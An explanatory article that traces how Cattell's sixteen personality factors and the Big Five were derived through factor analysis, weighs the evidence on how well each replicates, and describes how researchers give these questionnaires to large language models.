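# The Big Five and Cattell's 16PF as Frameworks for Describing AI Behaviour

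## What are the Big Five and the 16PF, and how are they applied to AI?

Psychologists use the Big Five and the 16PF to describe human personality. The Big Five has five broad traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (OCEAN). The 16PF, or Sixteen Personality Factor model, has sixteen narrower ones. The psychologist Raymond Cattell developed it from the 1940s onwards, and its questionnaire, also called the 16PF, first appeared in 1949. Both frameworks grew out of statistical work on the words people use to describe one another. Researchers now also apply them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

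A trait is a lasting tendency to behave, think or feel in a certain way, which individuals have to different degrees. Shyness is a trait, while nervousness before a particular speech is a passing state. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero et al., 2026) lists six features that psychologists commonly expect of a personality trait: it is internal to the person, is fairly stable over time, is consistent across situations, distinguishes one person from another, influences behaviour, and summarises that behaviour fairly. A questionnaire score alone does not establish any of these features, whether the score comes from a person or a model.

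### The two trait lists

Each trait is a scale with two ends, and most people fall somewhere between them.

| Big Five trait | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Conventional, prefers the familiar | Curious, imaginative, drawn to new ideas |
| Conscientiousness | Careless, disorganised, impulsive | Organised, diligent, self-controlled |
| Extraversion | Reserved, quiet, solitary | Outgoing, talkative, energetic |
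| Agreeableness | Critical, competitive, suspicious | Kind, cooperative, trusting |
| Neuroticism | Calm, even-tempered, secure | Anxious, irritable, easily upset |

The sixteen narrow traits of the 16PF are its primary factors. The letters are Cattell's own labels.

| 16PF primary factor | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth (A) | Reserved, detached, formal | Outgoing, kindly, attentive to others |
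| Reasoning (B) | Thinks concretely, struggles with abstract problems | Thinks abstractly, learns fast |
| Emotional Stability (C) | Reactive, changeable, easily upset | Steady, adaptive, mature |
| Dominance (E) | Deferential, avoids conflict | Assertive, forceful, competitive |
| Liveliness (F) | Serious, restrained, quiet | Spontaneous, enthusiastic, cheerful |
| Rule-Consciousness (G) | Expedient, nonconforming | Dutiful, conforming, moralistic |
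| Social Boldness (H) | Shy, timid, sensitive to threat | Venturesome, thick-skinned |
| Sensitivity (I) | Unsentimental, objective, tough-minded | Tender-minded, sentimental, aesthetic |
| Vigilance (L) | Trusting, accepting | Suspicious, sceptical |
| Abstractedness (M) | Practical, grounded | Absorbed in ideas, absent-minded |
| Privateness (N) | Forthright, unguarded | Discreet, gives little away |
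| Apprehension (O) | Self-assured, unworried | Self-doubting, prone to guilt |
| Openness to Change (Q1) | Traditional, attached to the familiar | Experimental, critical, freethinking |
| Self-Reliance (Q2) | Group-oriented, a joiner | Solitary, self-sufficient |
| Perfectionism (Q3) | Flexible, tolerates disorder | Organised, exacting, self-disciplined |
| Tension (Q4) | Relaxed, patient | Driven, impatient, tense |

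Reasoning differs from the other 16PF factors because it is an ability, which the test measures with problems to solve. Emotional Stability is scored in the opposite direction to neuroticism, so a calm person scores high on Emotional Stability and low on neuroticism. The two lists are also more similar than their lengths suggest, because the sixteen primary factors group under five global factors that resemble the Big Five, and Big Five researchers divide each trait into narrower facets, with six per trait in one widely used questionnaire.

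### How factor analysis finds a trait

Researchers cannot observe extraversion directly, so they use factor analysis to infer it from questionnaire answers. The method looks for a small number of underlying dimensions, called factors, that would account for the way many answers vary together.

Suppose several hundred people rate themselves on five statements. The table gives the correlation between each pair of statements, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relation between the answers and 0 means no linear relation. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

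| | Starts conversations | Enjoys parties | Talks to strangers | Worries a lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys parties | 0.56 | | | |
| Talks to strangers | 0.48 | 0.42 | | |
| Worries a lot | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Gets upset easily | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The items form two clusters, three sociable statements and two anxious ones, so two factors can summarise all five. A loading measures how strongly an item is related to a factor. If a single factor lies behind the three sociable items, the correlation between any two of them should equal the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 for starting conversations, 0.7 for enjoying parties and 0.6 for talking to strangers match the correlations exactly (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42). Squaring a loading gives the share of the differences in an item's answers that the factor accounts for, which is 64% for starting conversations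 and 36% for talking to strangers. The rest is specific to the item or is noise. The two anxious items have only one correlation between them, which is not enough to determine both loadings, so analysts prefer at least three items per factor.

Real data are never this tidy. With hundreds of items, a computer searches for the loadings that come closest to reproducing the whole table of correlations. The analyst must still decide how many factors to keep and whether to let them correlate with each other, and Cattell and the Big Five researchers made different choices on both. The calculation produces only a column of loadings for each factor, so the analyst chooses a name such as "extraversion" by interpreting which items load highly.

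### Reliability, validity and measurement invariance

Reliability is how consistently a scale measures whatever it measures. One common index, Cronbach's alpha, asks whether the items on a scale agree with each other. For *k* items with an average intercorrelation of *r*, on a common footing, it is approximately

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Alpha rises when a scale's items correlate more strongly or when there are more of them, so a high value can also mean that the items are repetitive. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) is a free collection of over 3,000 questionnaire items and 250 scales, some of which approximate commercial tests. Its *A Comparison Between the Scales in Cattell's 16 Personality Factor Questionnaire (16PF)* reports an alpha of 0.72 for the 16PF's Warmth scale, which has 11 items with an average intercorrelation of 0.19. The IPIP's own Warmth scale has 10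 items with an average intercorrelation of 0.30, and its alpha is 0.80.

Validity is how far the evidence supports the meaning given to a score. If a model consistently gave agreeable answers on a questionnaire but behaved disagreeably everywhere else, the scale would be reliable but the usual reading of it would be wrong. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) separates three kinds of evidence. Convergent validity means that two tests of the same trait agree, discriminant validity that tests of different traits agree much less, and criterion validity that the score relates to outside measures as theory predicts. To check all three, the researchers gave models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, a second one of 44 items, and 11 tests of related matters. Those 11 tests were also questionnaires, so finding the predicted relationships with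 them is weaker evidence than a match with observed behaviour.

Two groups' scores on a personality test can be compared only if the test relates to its traits in the same way in both groups, a condition called measurement invariance. For example, people's answers to the standard conscientiousness item "I leave my belongings around" reflect how tidy they are. A language model has no belongings, so its answer may reflect something else, such as which reply makes a better impression. If the item's loading (how strongly it relates to the trait) differs between people and models, the questionnaire is measuring different things in the two groups. Even if the loadings are equal, one group may give higher answers than the other at the same level of the trait, in which case their average scores aren't comparable.

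The 16PF scores people on a ten-point scale with a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 2, based on a large sample of people, so an 8 is well above most people. A model's score of 4.2 out of 5 for agreeableness doesn't show how the model compares with such a sample. Putting the model on the human scale assumes measurement invariance, meaning that the test measures the same trait in the same way in models and people, and this is in doubt.

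### How a questionnaire is put to a language model

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. After training on vast amounts of human writing, it can continue a text in the manner of almost any author. Developers then train it further on examples of good replies and on judgements of which replies are better. This stage, often called alignment training, gives the model a default persona, the character it presents when a user hasn't asked for another. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) describes that default as a "compliant assistant", high in openness and agreeableness and low in neuroticism. In *Personality Without Persons?* (2026), Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues compared models before and after the further training and found evidence that it moves Big Five scores towards the socially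 desirable end. A prompt of a sentence or two can replace the default with another persona.

A person filling in an IPIP form rates short statements about themselves from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 5 ("very accurate"). On the 50-item form, respondents are instructed to describe themselves relative to acquaintances of the same sex and roughly the same age. This comparison has no obvious counterpart for a model, and researchers usually drop it and put the statement and the scale into a prompt.

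Serapio-García and colleagues asked each item in a separate prompt, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. Each prompt contained a short biography for the model to match (one mentions a taste for mushroom ravioli and a mother who works at a bank), followed by the item and the five answer options. The researchers measured the probability that the model assigned to each option as the next piece of text, and took the most likely option as its answer. Others send many items at once and read the model's written reply. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) does this, with prompts that include the line "You can only reply from 1 to 5". This restriction helps because many chatbots decline questions about their own opinions and experiences. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition*, list it as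 one of several workarounds, along with rewording the items in the third person and assigning the model a role.

Scoring takes one extra step for reverse-keyed items, where agreement indicates less of the trait. Two extraversion items from the 50-item form, which *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reprints with their keys, are "I am the life of the party" (positive) and "I don't talk a lot" (negative). Say that a model assigns these probabilities to the answers for "I don't talk a lot":

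| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55% | 20% | 15% | 5% |

The most likely answer is 2, "moderately inaccurate". IPIP reverse-scores negative items, so the score is 6 − 2 = 4, on the extraverted side. If the model answers 3 to the party item, which is not reversed, its mean over the two items is 3.5. The full form has ten items per trait. IPIP sums the item scores, while many studies average them, but both methods rank respondents identically as long as everyone answers every item.

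Reverse-keyed items protect against a respondent who agrees with everything. A model that answers 4 throughout scores 4 on the positive items and 2 on the negative ones, so its mean on a balanced scale is 3, the midpoint. An unbalanced scale gives less protection. IPIP's Warmth scale has seven positive items and three negative ones, so the same answers would score 3.4. This matters in practice because some language models tend to give the same answer whatever the item, as Wen and colleagues report.

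Factor analysis needs many respondents who differ, but a single model is only one respondent, a problem with no parallel in human testing. Serapio-García and colleagues created differences by running each test 1,250 times with varied biographies and wordings. The biographies produce variation among characters that one model can play. Zierahn and colleagues instead studied variation among models themselves, testing 244 models from 49 families. A trait structure found in one kind of variation need not appear in the other.

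### Three uses, and an uneven literature

Researchers want to use these frameworks to describe, predict and set a model's behaviour. A description is a profile of how the model answers or writes, perhaps for comparison with another model. Prediction is more demanding, because a score has to carry over to behaviour the questionnaire didn't test, such as whether the model flatters its users. To set behaviour, which is called trait induction, a developer picks a trait and tries to produce it by prompting, further training, or steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's internal activations. Serapio-García and colleagues induced traits by prompting, using 104 trait adjectives and nine levels of intensity.

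Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another. The word "warm" in a prompt may reliably produce warm replies even if the model's default Warmth score predicts nothing. When a trait has been set, it also needs to be checked with more than the items used to set it, because the model may only have learned how to answer those items. *FATE-5* (2026), a method for adjusting the Big Five by degrees, therefore uses separate questionnaires for training and evaluation, and also evaluates dialogue.

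Most of this work uses the Big Five. In *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement of Human Psychology*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) include a table of personality frameworks that cites six language-model studies for the Big Five and one for the 16PF. They count the 16PF among the frameworks "underrepresented or entirely absent" from such research. The six-to-one ratio is a rough indication, because their survey mainly concerns models that assess people. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* omits the 16PF from its list of personality inventories. Licensing is a likely reason the 16PF is used less, since it is a commercial test and Li and colleagues attribute the absence of three other commercial tests to copyright restrictions.

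*SAC* (2025), the main 16PF study of AI models, avoids the problem by using PERS-16, a test made up of 163 public IPIP items. Its results therefore come from scales that are closely related to Cattell's but not identical. In people, IPIP's Warmth scale correlates with the 16PF's at 0.64, or 0.84 after correcting for the unreliability of both. For Reasoning, which IPIP replaces with a scale named Intellect, the figures are 0.51 and 0.69.

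## Why did Cattell find sixteen factors and others five?

Cattell and the first Big Five researchers started from the same English trait words, and several of them analysed the same 35 rating scales. Their totals differ mainly because Cattell kept small factors that the others discarded and added four factors he found only in questionnaires. The Big Five researchers kept the factors that reappeared from one sample to the next, usually five. Both totals also depend on which words went into the analysis.

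### From the dictionary to 35 rating scales

The lexical hypothesis is the idea that people coin words for the personality differences that matter to them, so a dictionary holds a fairly complete list of traits. In *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits* (1993), Goldberg names Francis Galton, writing in 1884, as one of the first scientists to recognise it. In 1936 the psychologists Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected 17,953 words for human behaviour from an unabridged Webster's dictionary. They classed 4,504 of these as names of real traits and the rest as temporary states, social evaluations, or metaphorical and doubtful terms.

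Cattell set out to shorten the list in *The Description of Personality* (1943). He assumed that language covers every area of personality that has mattered to people, but he conceded that trait words describe behaviour as it affects other people, and that there are few for other behaviour. For example, he noted that we lack trait words for light and heavy sitters, because how heavily someone sits affects only the chair.

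Two readers, a psychologist and a student of literature, sorted the words into groups of synonyms with no target number in mind. Most groups also included the opposite term, which made them two-ended scales. The readers ended up with about 160 groups of very uneven size (48 synonyms for "talkative", six for "clever"). Cattell then added the types and syndromes that psychologists had proposed over the previous century or so, and was astonished that they required almost no new groups. Adding interests and abilities brought the list to 171.

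Cattell next used ratings to shorten the list of traits. He had 100 adults rated, each by one close acquaintance who judged the person above or below average on every trait. He wanted a cross-section of the population, so his sample included janitors, domestic servants, a lumberjack and a Nova Scotian fisherman. The ratings gave 14,535 correlations between traits. He looked for clusters in which every trait correlated at 0.45 or more with every other, and listed 60 of them. He eventually derived 35 scales from these, few enough for one researcher to factor-analyse.

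This last step is the weakest. With 100 people and above-or-below ratings, a correlation of 0.45 has a standard error of about 0.13, so some of the clusters must have been due to chance. Among the traits that belonged to no cluster, Cattell kept only those he thought important enough in practice. Everyone who later used the 35 scales started from this selection of traits.

### Twelve factors from ratings and four from questionnaires

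Between 1945 and 1948 Cattell published three factor analyses of ratings on the 35 scales, two of men and one of women, and found eleven or twelve factors in each. The second sample of men, 133 students who rated the others in their fraternity house or dormitory, yielded eleven factors, and Cattell matched nine or ten of them to factors from his first study. Tupes and Christal (1961), in *Recurrent Personality Factors Based on Trait Ratings*, later objected that many of Cattell's factors had loadings too small for most analysts to interpret.

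Cattell didn't think ratings by acquaintances were enough, so he also collected questionnaire answers and objective test scores. In the questionnaires he identified twelve factors that he matched to the rating factors, and four more that he thought only self-report could reveal. The twelve have plain letters, from Warmth (A) to Apprehension (O), which continue the series from the ratings. The four questionnaire factors are Openness to Change (Q1), Self-Reliance (Q2), Perfectionism (Q3) and Tension (Q4). Sixteen is therefore a total across two kinds of data, and none of Cattell's three analyses of the 35 scales produced sixteen factors.

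### Five factors from the same scales

Donald Fiske was the first to get five factors from Cattell's variables. In 1949 he analysed ratings of 128 trainee clinical psychologists on 22 scales adapted from Cattell's, and found much the same five factors whether the ratings came from the trainees themselves, their teammates or staff. He did not follow up the result. Other psychologists had their own systems by then, and McCrae and John (1992) describe the factor studies of the period as adding another layer of controversy.

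Tupes and Christal, who worked for the US Air Force, wanted to know whether the disagreements came from the people in the samples or from the analysts. They applied the same procedure to eight sets of ratings, including Cattell's and Fiske's.

| People rated | Number | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force officer candidates | 790 | Classmates, after three weeks to a year |
| Officer candidates, before training | 125 | Fellow candidates, after three days |
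| The same candidates, near the end of training | 125 | Classmates, after about six months |
| Air Force officers, mostly majors | about 500 | Classmates, after two months |
| Cattell's male students | 133 | Housemates |
| Cattell's female students | 140 | Fellow students |
| Fiske's trainees | 128 | Three teammates, after a week |
| The same trainees | 128 | Three assessment staff |

Five factors appeared in all eight analyses. Tupes and Christal called them Surgency (an older name for extraversion), Agreeableness, Dependability, Emotional Stability and Culture. The only irregularity was that Culture split in two among the female students.

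The eight results are less independent than they look. Tupes and Christal found the five factors in the largest sample first. In the others, they began with five factors built from groups of scales, added up to seven more, and tried to eliminate the weak ones. They admitted that they had not worked blind and had used "a little subjective judgment". As a check, they gave statisticians the correlations for the 500 officers, without the variable names, for rotation by computer. The statisticians kept six factors, but the sixth had no loading above 0.24. The other five matched the hand-made solution, with no loading differing by more than 0.2. This is good evidence that five factors described those ratings well. Tupes and Christal thought it unlikely that these were the only fundamental factors, because they left a good deal of variation in some of the 35 scales unexplained.

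Warren Norman's 1963 study, which made the five factors better known, used 20 scales for rating other people, drawn from Cattell's rating variables. *The Comparative Validity of Questionnaire Data (16PF Scales) and Objective Test Data* (Goldberg, Norman and Schwartz, 1972) reprints the scales, one of which contrasts "Talks a lot, to everybody" with "Says very little". Some accounts mistakenly credit Norman with reducing the 16PF itself to five factors. The students in this part of the research did complete the 16PF, but as a separate questionnaire. Norman had chosen four scales to represent each of the five factors already found, so his study could confirm that those scales grouped as expected but could not rule out a sixth factor, for which he had included no scales.

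Norman compiled a new list of about 2,800 trait terms, hoping to find dimensions that Cattell's scales had missed. In 1990, Goldberg used 1,431 adjectives from that list, grouped into 75 clusters, to look for such dimensions. He got nearly identical five-factor structures from ten different methods of analysis. In further samples, with 479 common adjectives, no factor after the fifth reappeared consistently. Goldberg's studies are stronger evidence for five factors than Norman's because they did not depend on Cattell's 35 scales.

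John Digman started with more factors and eventually settled on five. In the early 1960s he found eight factors in teachers' ratings of children. Cattell obtained the same correlations, extracted twelve factors and published them first. Digman later preferred ten. In 1978, while preparing classic data sets for a course, he found clerical errors in two of Cattell's correlation tables. He also noticed that the studies agreed closely when he rotated five factors from each, but no longer agreed when he rotated six or more. He and Naomi Takemoto-Chock published this comparison of six studies in 1981. According to Digman (1997), psychologists had virtually ignored the five-factor model until the 1980s.

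Paul Costa and Robert McCrae brought the five factors into questionnaires. Their NEO inventory originally measured neuroticism, extraversion and openness. After Goldberg showed them his results in 1983, they added agreeableness and conscientiousness. The 1992 revision, the NEO-PI-R, has 240 items and six facets for each trait.

### How many factors to keep

An analysis of 35 variables can produce up to 35 factors, most of them trivial, so the analyst needs a rule for how many to keep. The usual rules are based on eigenvalues. A factor's eigenvalue is the amount of variation in the data that it accounts for, counting each variable as one unit. The five invented questionnaire items used earlier to explain factor analysis give eigenvalues of 1.98, 1.50, 0.59, 0.50 and 0.43, which add up to five.

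Henry Kaiser's rule is to keep every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, on the grounds that a factor should account for more variance than a single variable does. In Cattell's scree test, from 1966, the analyst plots the eigenvalues in descending order and keeps the factors before the point where the steep slope gives way to a flat tail, like the loose stones (scree) at the foot of a cliff. In parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, the analyst generates random data for the same number of people and variables and keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed those from the random data. For five unrelated items and 300 people, the largest random eigenvalue would be about 1.2. All three rules give two factors in this example.

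Choosing the number of factors is harder with real data. With 35 unrelated variables and 133 people, the size of Cattell's second male sample, chance alone would produce a largest eigenvalue of about 2.2 and roughly fifteen eigenvalues above 1, so Kaiser's rule would keep about fifteen factors made of noise. A scree plot may have two bends or none, and analysts then disagree about how many factors to keep. In simulations with a known number of factors, parallel analysis usually comes closest to that number, although it can miss small factors.

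Cattell had settled on his twelve rating factors before any of these rules existed. He thought it worse to keep too few factors than too many, because stopping early merges separate traits. The Big Five researchers in effect kept only the factors that replicated. Keeping more factors lets in noise, while requiring every factor to reappear in every sample biases the results towards broad factors that many of the variables measure.

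Cattell's 35 scales were a poor basis for deciding how many factors there are. Twelve factors would have fewer than three scales each on average, which is below the usual minimum. A real but narrow trait might have only one or two scales, and would then look like noise. Cattell himself wrote in 1943 that an analyst can extract only the factors for which the chosen traits provide material.

The fifth factor shows how much the choice of scales can matter. As Goldberg recounts, Cattell originally had several scales for intellect but replaced them with an intelligence test in his 1947 study. He left the test out of his later studies, and the remaining scales mostly concerned refinement and artistic taste. Tupes and Christal therefore named the factor Culture. When researchers put words such as "curious" and "creative" back in, Intellect or Openness became the better name.

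### How rotation changes what a factor means

After deciding how many factors to keep, the analyst has to choose how to orient them. Loadings are like coordinates on a map whose axes are the factors. Turning the axes changes the coordinates but not the distances between places. Similarly, rotating the factors changes the loadings but not how well the factors reproduce the correlations.

The table gives invented loadings for four traits on two factors. In the second pair of columns, both axes have turned by 30 degrees.

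| Trait | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 1, rotated | Factor 2, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.69 | −0.40 |
| Assertive | 0.70 | −0.40 | 0.41 | −0.70 |
| Warm | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Kind | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.69 |

We get the correlation between two traits by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding the results. For "talkative" and "warm", this gives 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.00 × 0.60 = 0.48 before rotation. After rotation, it gives 0.69 × 0.82 − 0.40 × 0.22, which also rounds to 0.48, so both versions fit the data equally well.

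The names would change, though. Before rotation, Factor 1 is a lively, forceful extraversion, Factor 2 is agreeableness, and "warm" belongs equally to both. After rotation, "warm" becomes the best marker of Factor 1, which is now closer to sociable friendliness, and Factor 2 contrasts kind people with assertive ones. The rotated factors resemble the 16PF, where Warmth contributes to the global factor Extraversion and Dominance to the global factor Independence. Versions of the Big Five also differ in where they place warmth. Goldberg points out that it is a facet of extraversion in the NEO inventory but part of agreeableness in the models derived from trait words.

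Analysts usually choose the position of the axes that gives the simplest structure, in which each variable loads strongly on one factor and weakly on the rest. Kaiser's varimax, the method Tupes and Christal's statisticians used, finds such a position automatically while keeping the axes at right angles. This orthogonal rotation produces uncorrelated factors. In an oblique rotation, the angle between the axes can vary, and its cosine is the correlation between the factors, so two factors 60 degrees apart correlate at 0.5.

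Cattell insisted on oblique rotation because he saw no reason why separate traits should be unrelated in nature. Height and weight, for example, are distinct but correlated. Because oblique rotation let the sixteen primary factors correlate, Cattell could also factor-analyse those correlations to obtain the global factors. He could not have done this with strictly orthogonal factors, which are uncorrelated.

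In practice, the Big Five are also somewhat correlated. Goldberg and colleagues averaged each student's ratings on the four scales for each trait and found that Agreeableness and Emotional Stability correlated at 0.46. Digman's 1997 paper groups the five under two broader factors.

Rotation explains why the five global factors of the 16PF do not exactly match the Big Five, and how Cattell could have two levels of traits in one model. It does not explain the difference between sixteen and five, because rotating twelve factors, by either method, still leaves twelve. Digman used oblique rotation when he believed in eight factors and then in ten, and comparing studies changed his mind.

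### Do the sixteen factors replicate?

The two parallel forms of the 16PF were supposed to measure the same sixteen traits with different questions, but an early study found that they agreed poorly. Goldberg and colleagues gave both forms to 82 men from fraternities at the University of Michigan, and the average correlation between the two versions of a scale was only 0.37. The highest was 0.71, for Social Boldness, while the two versions of the scale now called Privateness were practically unrelated, at −0.09. If two forms correlate at *r*, combining them into one longer test gives a reliability of 2*r* / (1 + *r*). For a correlation of 0.37 that is 0.54, which is better but still low. Some of the traits also overlapped heavily, with Apprehension and Tension correlating at 0.73. The sample was small and unusually uniform, and the test's handbook reported higher figures, but these results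 are hard to reconcile with sixteen distinct and well-measured traits.

A more direct test is to factor-analyse the individual questions and see whether sixteen groups emerge. Edgar Howarth and James Browne did this in 1971 and concluded that the 16PF did not measure the primary factors it was supposed to. In 1982 Paul Barrett and Paul Kline tested nearly 500 people and could not recover the sixteen factors from single questions or from small groups of them. In 1989 Gerald Matthews reported twelve primary factors.

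Cattell and Samuel Krug replied in 1986 that such failures came from faulty technique. They argued that answers to single questions are unreliable, a problem Barrett and Kline's bundles were meant to address, and that critics had often extracted too few factors or stopped rotating too soon. The objection has some merit, since separating sixteen correlated factors requires a large sample and good items. But it is also difficult to answer, because any analysis that does not find sixteen can be faulted for its technique.

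The Fifth Edition of 1993 is a better instrument. It has 185 items, about three-quarters of them from earlier editions, and many of those were reworded. Heather Cattell and Alan Mead's 2008 review of the test gives an average alpha of about 0.76 for the primary scales. Test-retest correlations average about 0.80 over two weeks and 0.70 over two months. These figures are respectable for short scales and show that each scale is fairly consistent, but they don't show that the scales are distinct from one another.

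Supporters of the 16PF cite more than 60 published studies in favour of its structure, but some of the largest concern the global factors. Krug and Edgar Johns analysed the scores of 17,381 people in 1986, and Scott Hofer, John Horn and Herbert Eber those of more than 30,000 in 1997. Both teams started from the sixteen scale scores and asked how these grouped into broader factors. The broader structure held up well across samples, and Hofer and colleagues called it "a robust five-factor structure". This kind of analysis assumes the sixteen scales, so it can't show that the answers to individual questions form sixteen groups. The evidence for the global factors is therefore much stronger than the evidence for exactly sixteen primary ones. The narrower scales may still be useful if they predict behaviour that the broad ones miss.

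### Do the five factors replicate?

The five factors have replicated better across different sets of words and different observers. Peabody and Goldberg (1989), in *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, used 57 scales chosen to represent common trait terms and found versions of the Big Five in all seven of their data sets. The match was very strong for the three largest factors. McCrae and Costa (1987), in *Validation of the Five-Factor Model of Personality Across Instruments and Observers*, found the five factors in 738 ratings of 275 adults by people who knew them. Correlations between these ratings and the adults' self-reports ranged from 0.25 to 0.62. This agreement is moderate, but it would be hard to explain if the factors existed only in people's images of themselves.

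The number of factors found across languages depends on the method. In 2005, McCrae and a large international team had 11,985 students in 50 cultures rate someone they knew on a translated NEO-PI-R. The American structure was clear in most of the cultures and recognisable in all of them. Because a translated questionnaire keeps the original choice of questions, this shows that the five factors can be found elsewhere, but not that speakers of other languages would have arrived at them independently. In 2010, Boele de Raad and colleagues compared trait structures derived from the native vocabularies of a dozen languages and concluded that only three factors, close to extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness, replicated fully.

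Most participants in these studies were students or other educated people. Michael Gurven and colleagues gave a translated Big Five questionnaire to 632 Tsimane adults, foragers and farmers in the Bolivian Amazon, and reported in 2013 that they did not find the five factors. Low literacy and translation problems may partly explain this, but the result still weakens any claim that the five factors are universal.

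### The case against five

Cattell never accepted the Big Five. In a 1995 article, "The fallacy of five factors in the personality sphere", he argued that its supporters had stopped extracting factors too early and mistaken broad, second-level factors for basic ones. Gregory Boyle, a psychologist who had worked with Cattell, developed the criticism over several papers, arguing that the Big Five covers less than 60% of the variation in normal personality traits, leaves out abnormal ones, and draws heavily on Norman's 20 scales, a small subset of Cattell's variables. He also objected to orthogonal rotation and to treating traits as fixed, when people change as they learn and age.

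The objection about Norman's scales is historically fair, but it is much weaker now that Goldberg has recovered the five factors from a far larger set of adjectives. The coverage figure is also a weaker objection than it seems, because any summary of many traits by a few must lose information. Goldberg wrote in 1993 that proponents had never intended to reduce personality to "a mere five traits". They regard the five as headings for narrower traits. On this reading, Cattell and his opponents agree that traits form a hierarchy but still disagree about whether anyone has identified the right set at the lower level.

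Jack Block made a more fundamental criticism in *Psychological Bulletin* in 1995, because his applied to factor analysis in general. A factor summarises which descriptions go together across many people, and Block saw no reason to assume that this reveals how any one personality works. He added that the trait words came from laypeople, that researchers had repeatedly preselected variables in ways that favoured five factors, and that Costa and McCrae had added two of their five traits to an existing questionnaire without a theoretical reason.

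Costa and McCrae replied that the five factors appear in questionnaires written from different theories, as well as in ratings by other people. In their reply, "So what do you propose we use instead?", Goldberg and Gerard Saucier defended the model as a description that makes no claim about causes. Their defence answers the charge of preselection better than it answers Block's main point. If the Big Five only describes the differences people see in one another, evidence for the five factors is not evidence of five mechanisms inside a person.

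### The lexical case for a sixth factor

The most successful challenge to the five-factor count came from researchers who accepted the lexical method. During the 1990s and early 2000s, studies of native trait words in several languages repeatedly produced a sixth factor, with terms such as "sincere", "fair" and "modest" at one end and "sly", "greedy" and "boastful" at the other. In 2004, Michael Ashton, Kibeom Lee and colleagues brought together the results for Dutch, French, German, Hungarian, Italian, Korean and Polish. They called the factor Honesty-Humility and the resulting six-factor model HEXACO.

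The other five factors in HEXACO do not match the Big Five exactly. Quick temper, which belongs to neuroticism in the Big Five, moves to the low end of agreeableness. Sentimentality moves from agreeableness to a factor called Emotionality, which also includes fearfulness and dependence on others. As in the example of "warm" and "assertive", changing the axes changes what familiar names mean, so "agreeableness" is a somewhat different trait in the two models.

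English had seemed an exception, but Ashton, Lee and Goldberg found a similar sixth factor when they analysed 1,710 English adjectives. Saucier's *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies* (2009) then examined studies that used a wider range of words in Chinese, English, Filipino, Greek, Hebrew, Spanish and Turkish. Six factors recurred across most of the studies, and the earlier six-factor model captured their content better than the Big Five did. De Raad's comparison found three fully replicable factors, which counts against six as well as five. However, several independent teams found the sixth factor in different languages, which gives it stronger support than most of Cattell's extra factors.

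## What do sixteen traits describe that five do not?

Sixteen traits can separate people who score alike on five, such as someone bold but cold and someone warm but shy. In studies of people, distinctions like this often improve predictions of behaviour, though by less than early research suggested. Psychologists can also make them without Cattell's model, by dividing the Big Five into ten, fifteen or thirty narrower traits.

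### How the sixteen traits group into five

Fifteen of the sixteen primary factors contribute to at least one global factor. The table lists the factors that raise each global score, those that lower it, and the closest Big Five trait.

| Global factor | Primaries that raise it | Primaries that lower it | Nearest Big Five trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Warmth, Liveliness, Social Boldness | Privateness, Self-Reliance | Extraversion |
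| Anxiety | Vigilance, Apprehension, Tension | Emotional Stability | Neuroticism |
| Tough-Mindedness | None | Warmth, Sensitivity, Abstractedness, Openness to Change | Low openness |
| Independence | Dominance, Social Boldness, Vigilance, Openness to Change | None | Low agreeableness, in part |
| Self-Control | Rule-Consciousness, Perfectionism | Liveliness, Abstractedness | Conscientiousness |

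Anxiety matches neuroticism well, since both cover worry, tension and being easily upset. The two versions of extraversion are also close, although the 16PF includes frankness about oneself (low Privateness). Self-Control shares order and dutifulness with conscientiousness but adds seriousness and practicality, so a diligent person who is also lively and absent-minded may score lower on it than on conscientiousness. Tough-Mindedness is roughly the opposite of openness, except that reserved people score as more tough-minded than warm people, and warmth is not part of openness in the Big Five.

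Six primaries each count towards two global factors: Warmth, Liveliness, Social Boldness, Vigilance, Abstractedness and Openness to Change. Liveliness, for example, raises Extraversion and lowers Self-Control. The NEO inventory instead assigns each of its thirty facets to one broad trait. Paunonen (1998) says in *Hierarchical Organization of Personality and Prediction of Behavior* that models of this kind are tidier but less realistic, because a narrow trait can be related to more than one broad factor. *An Investigation of the Factor Structure of the 16PF, Version 5* found that the items of each primary scale fitted a single factor well, while the arrangement into global factors fitted slightly less well.

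### Where the match is poor

Independence in the 16PF is a different trait from low agreeableness, though accounts of the 16PF often pair them. Of its component traits, Dominance and Social Boldness are close to extraversion, and Openness to Change is close to openness. Only Vigilance, which is suspicion of other people, mainly reflects low agreeableness. A trusting, generous campaigner who argues with everyone and welcomes new ideas could score high on Independence, while a spiteful person who avoids confrontation could score low on both Independence and agreeableness.

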